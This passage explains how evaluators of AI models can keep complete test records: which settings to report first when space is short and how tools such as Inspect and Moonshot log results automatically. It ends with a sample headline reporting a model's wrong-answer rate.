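Full records also take work, and the International Network leaves open which steps evaluators with few resources should prioritize. Much of the record already exists in the files that run the test, and the network notes that software such as Inspect and Moonshot can log results automatically. When space is short, the prompt's instructions, model version, reasoning effort, search setting and denominator should come before the exact temperature, which has had little effect on average rates in tests of recent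 models. Even a headline can include most of these: "Larch 3 (August version, API, medium effort, no search) gave wrong answers in 28% of replies to 500 questions, with no instruction about abstaining."
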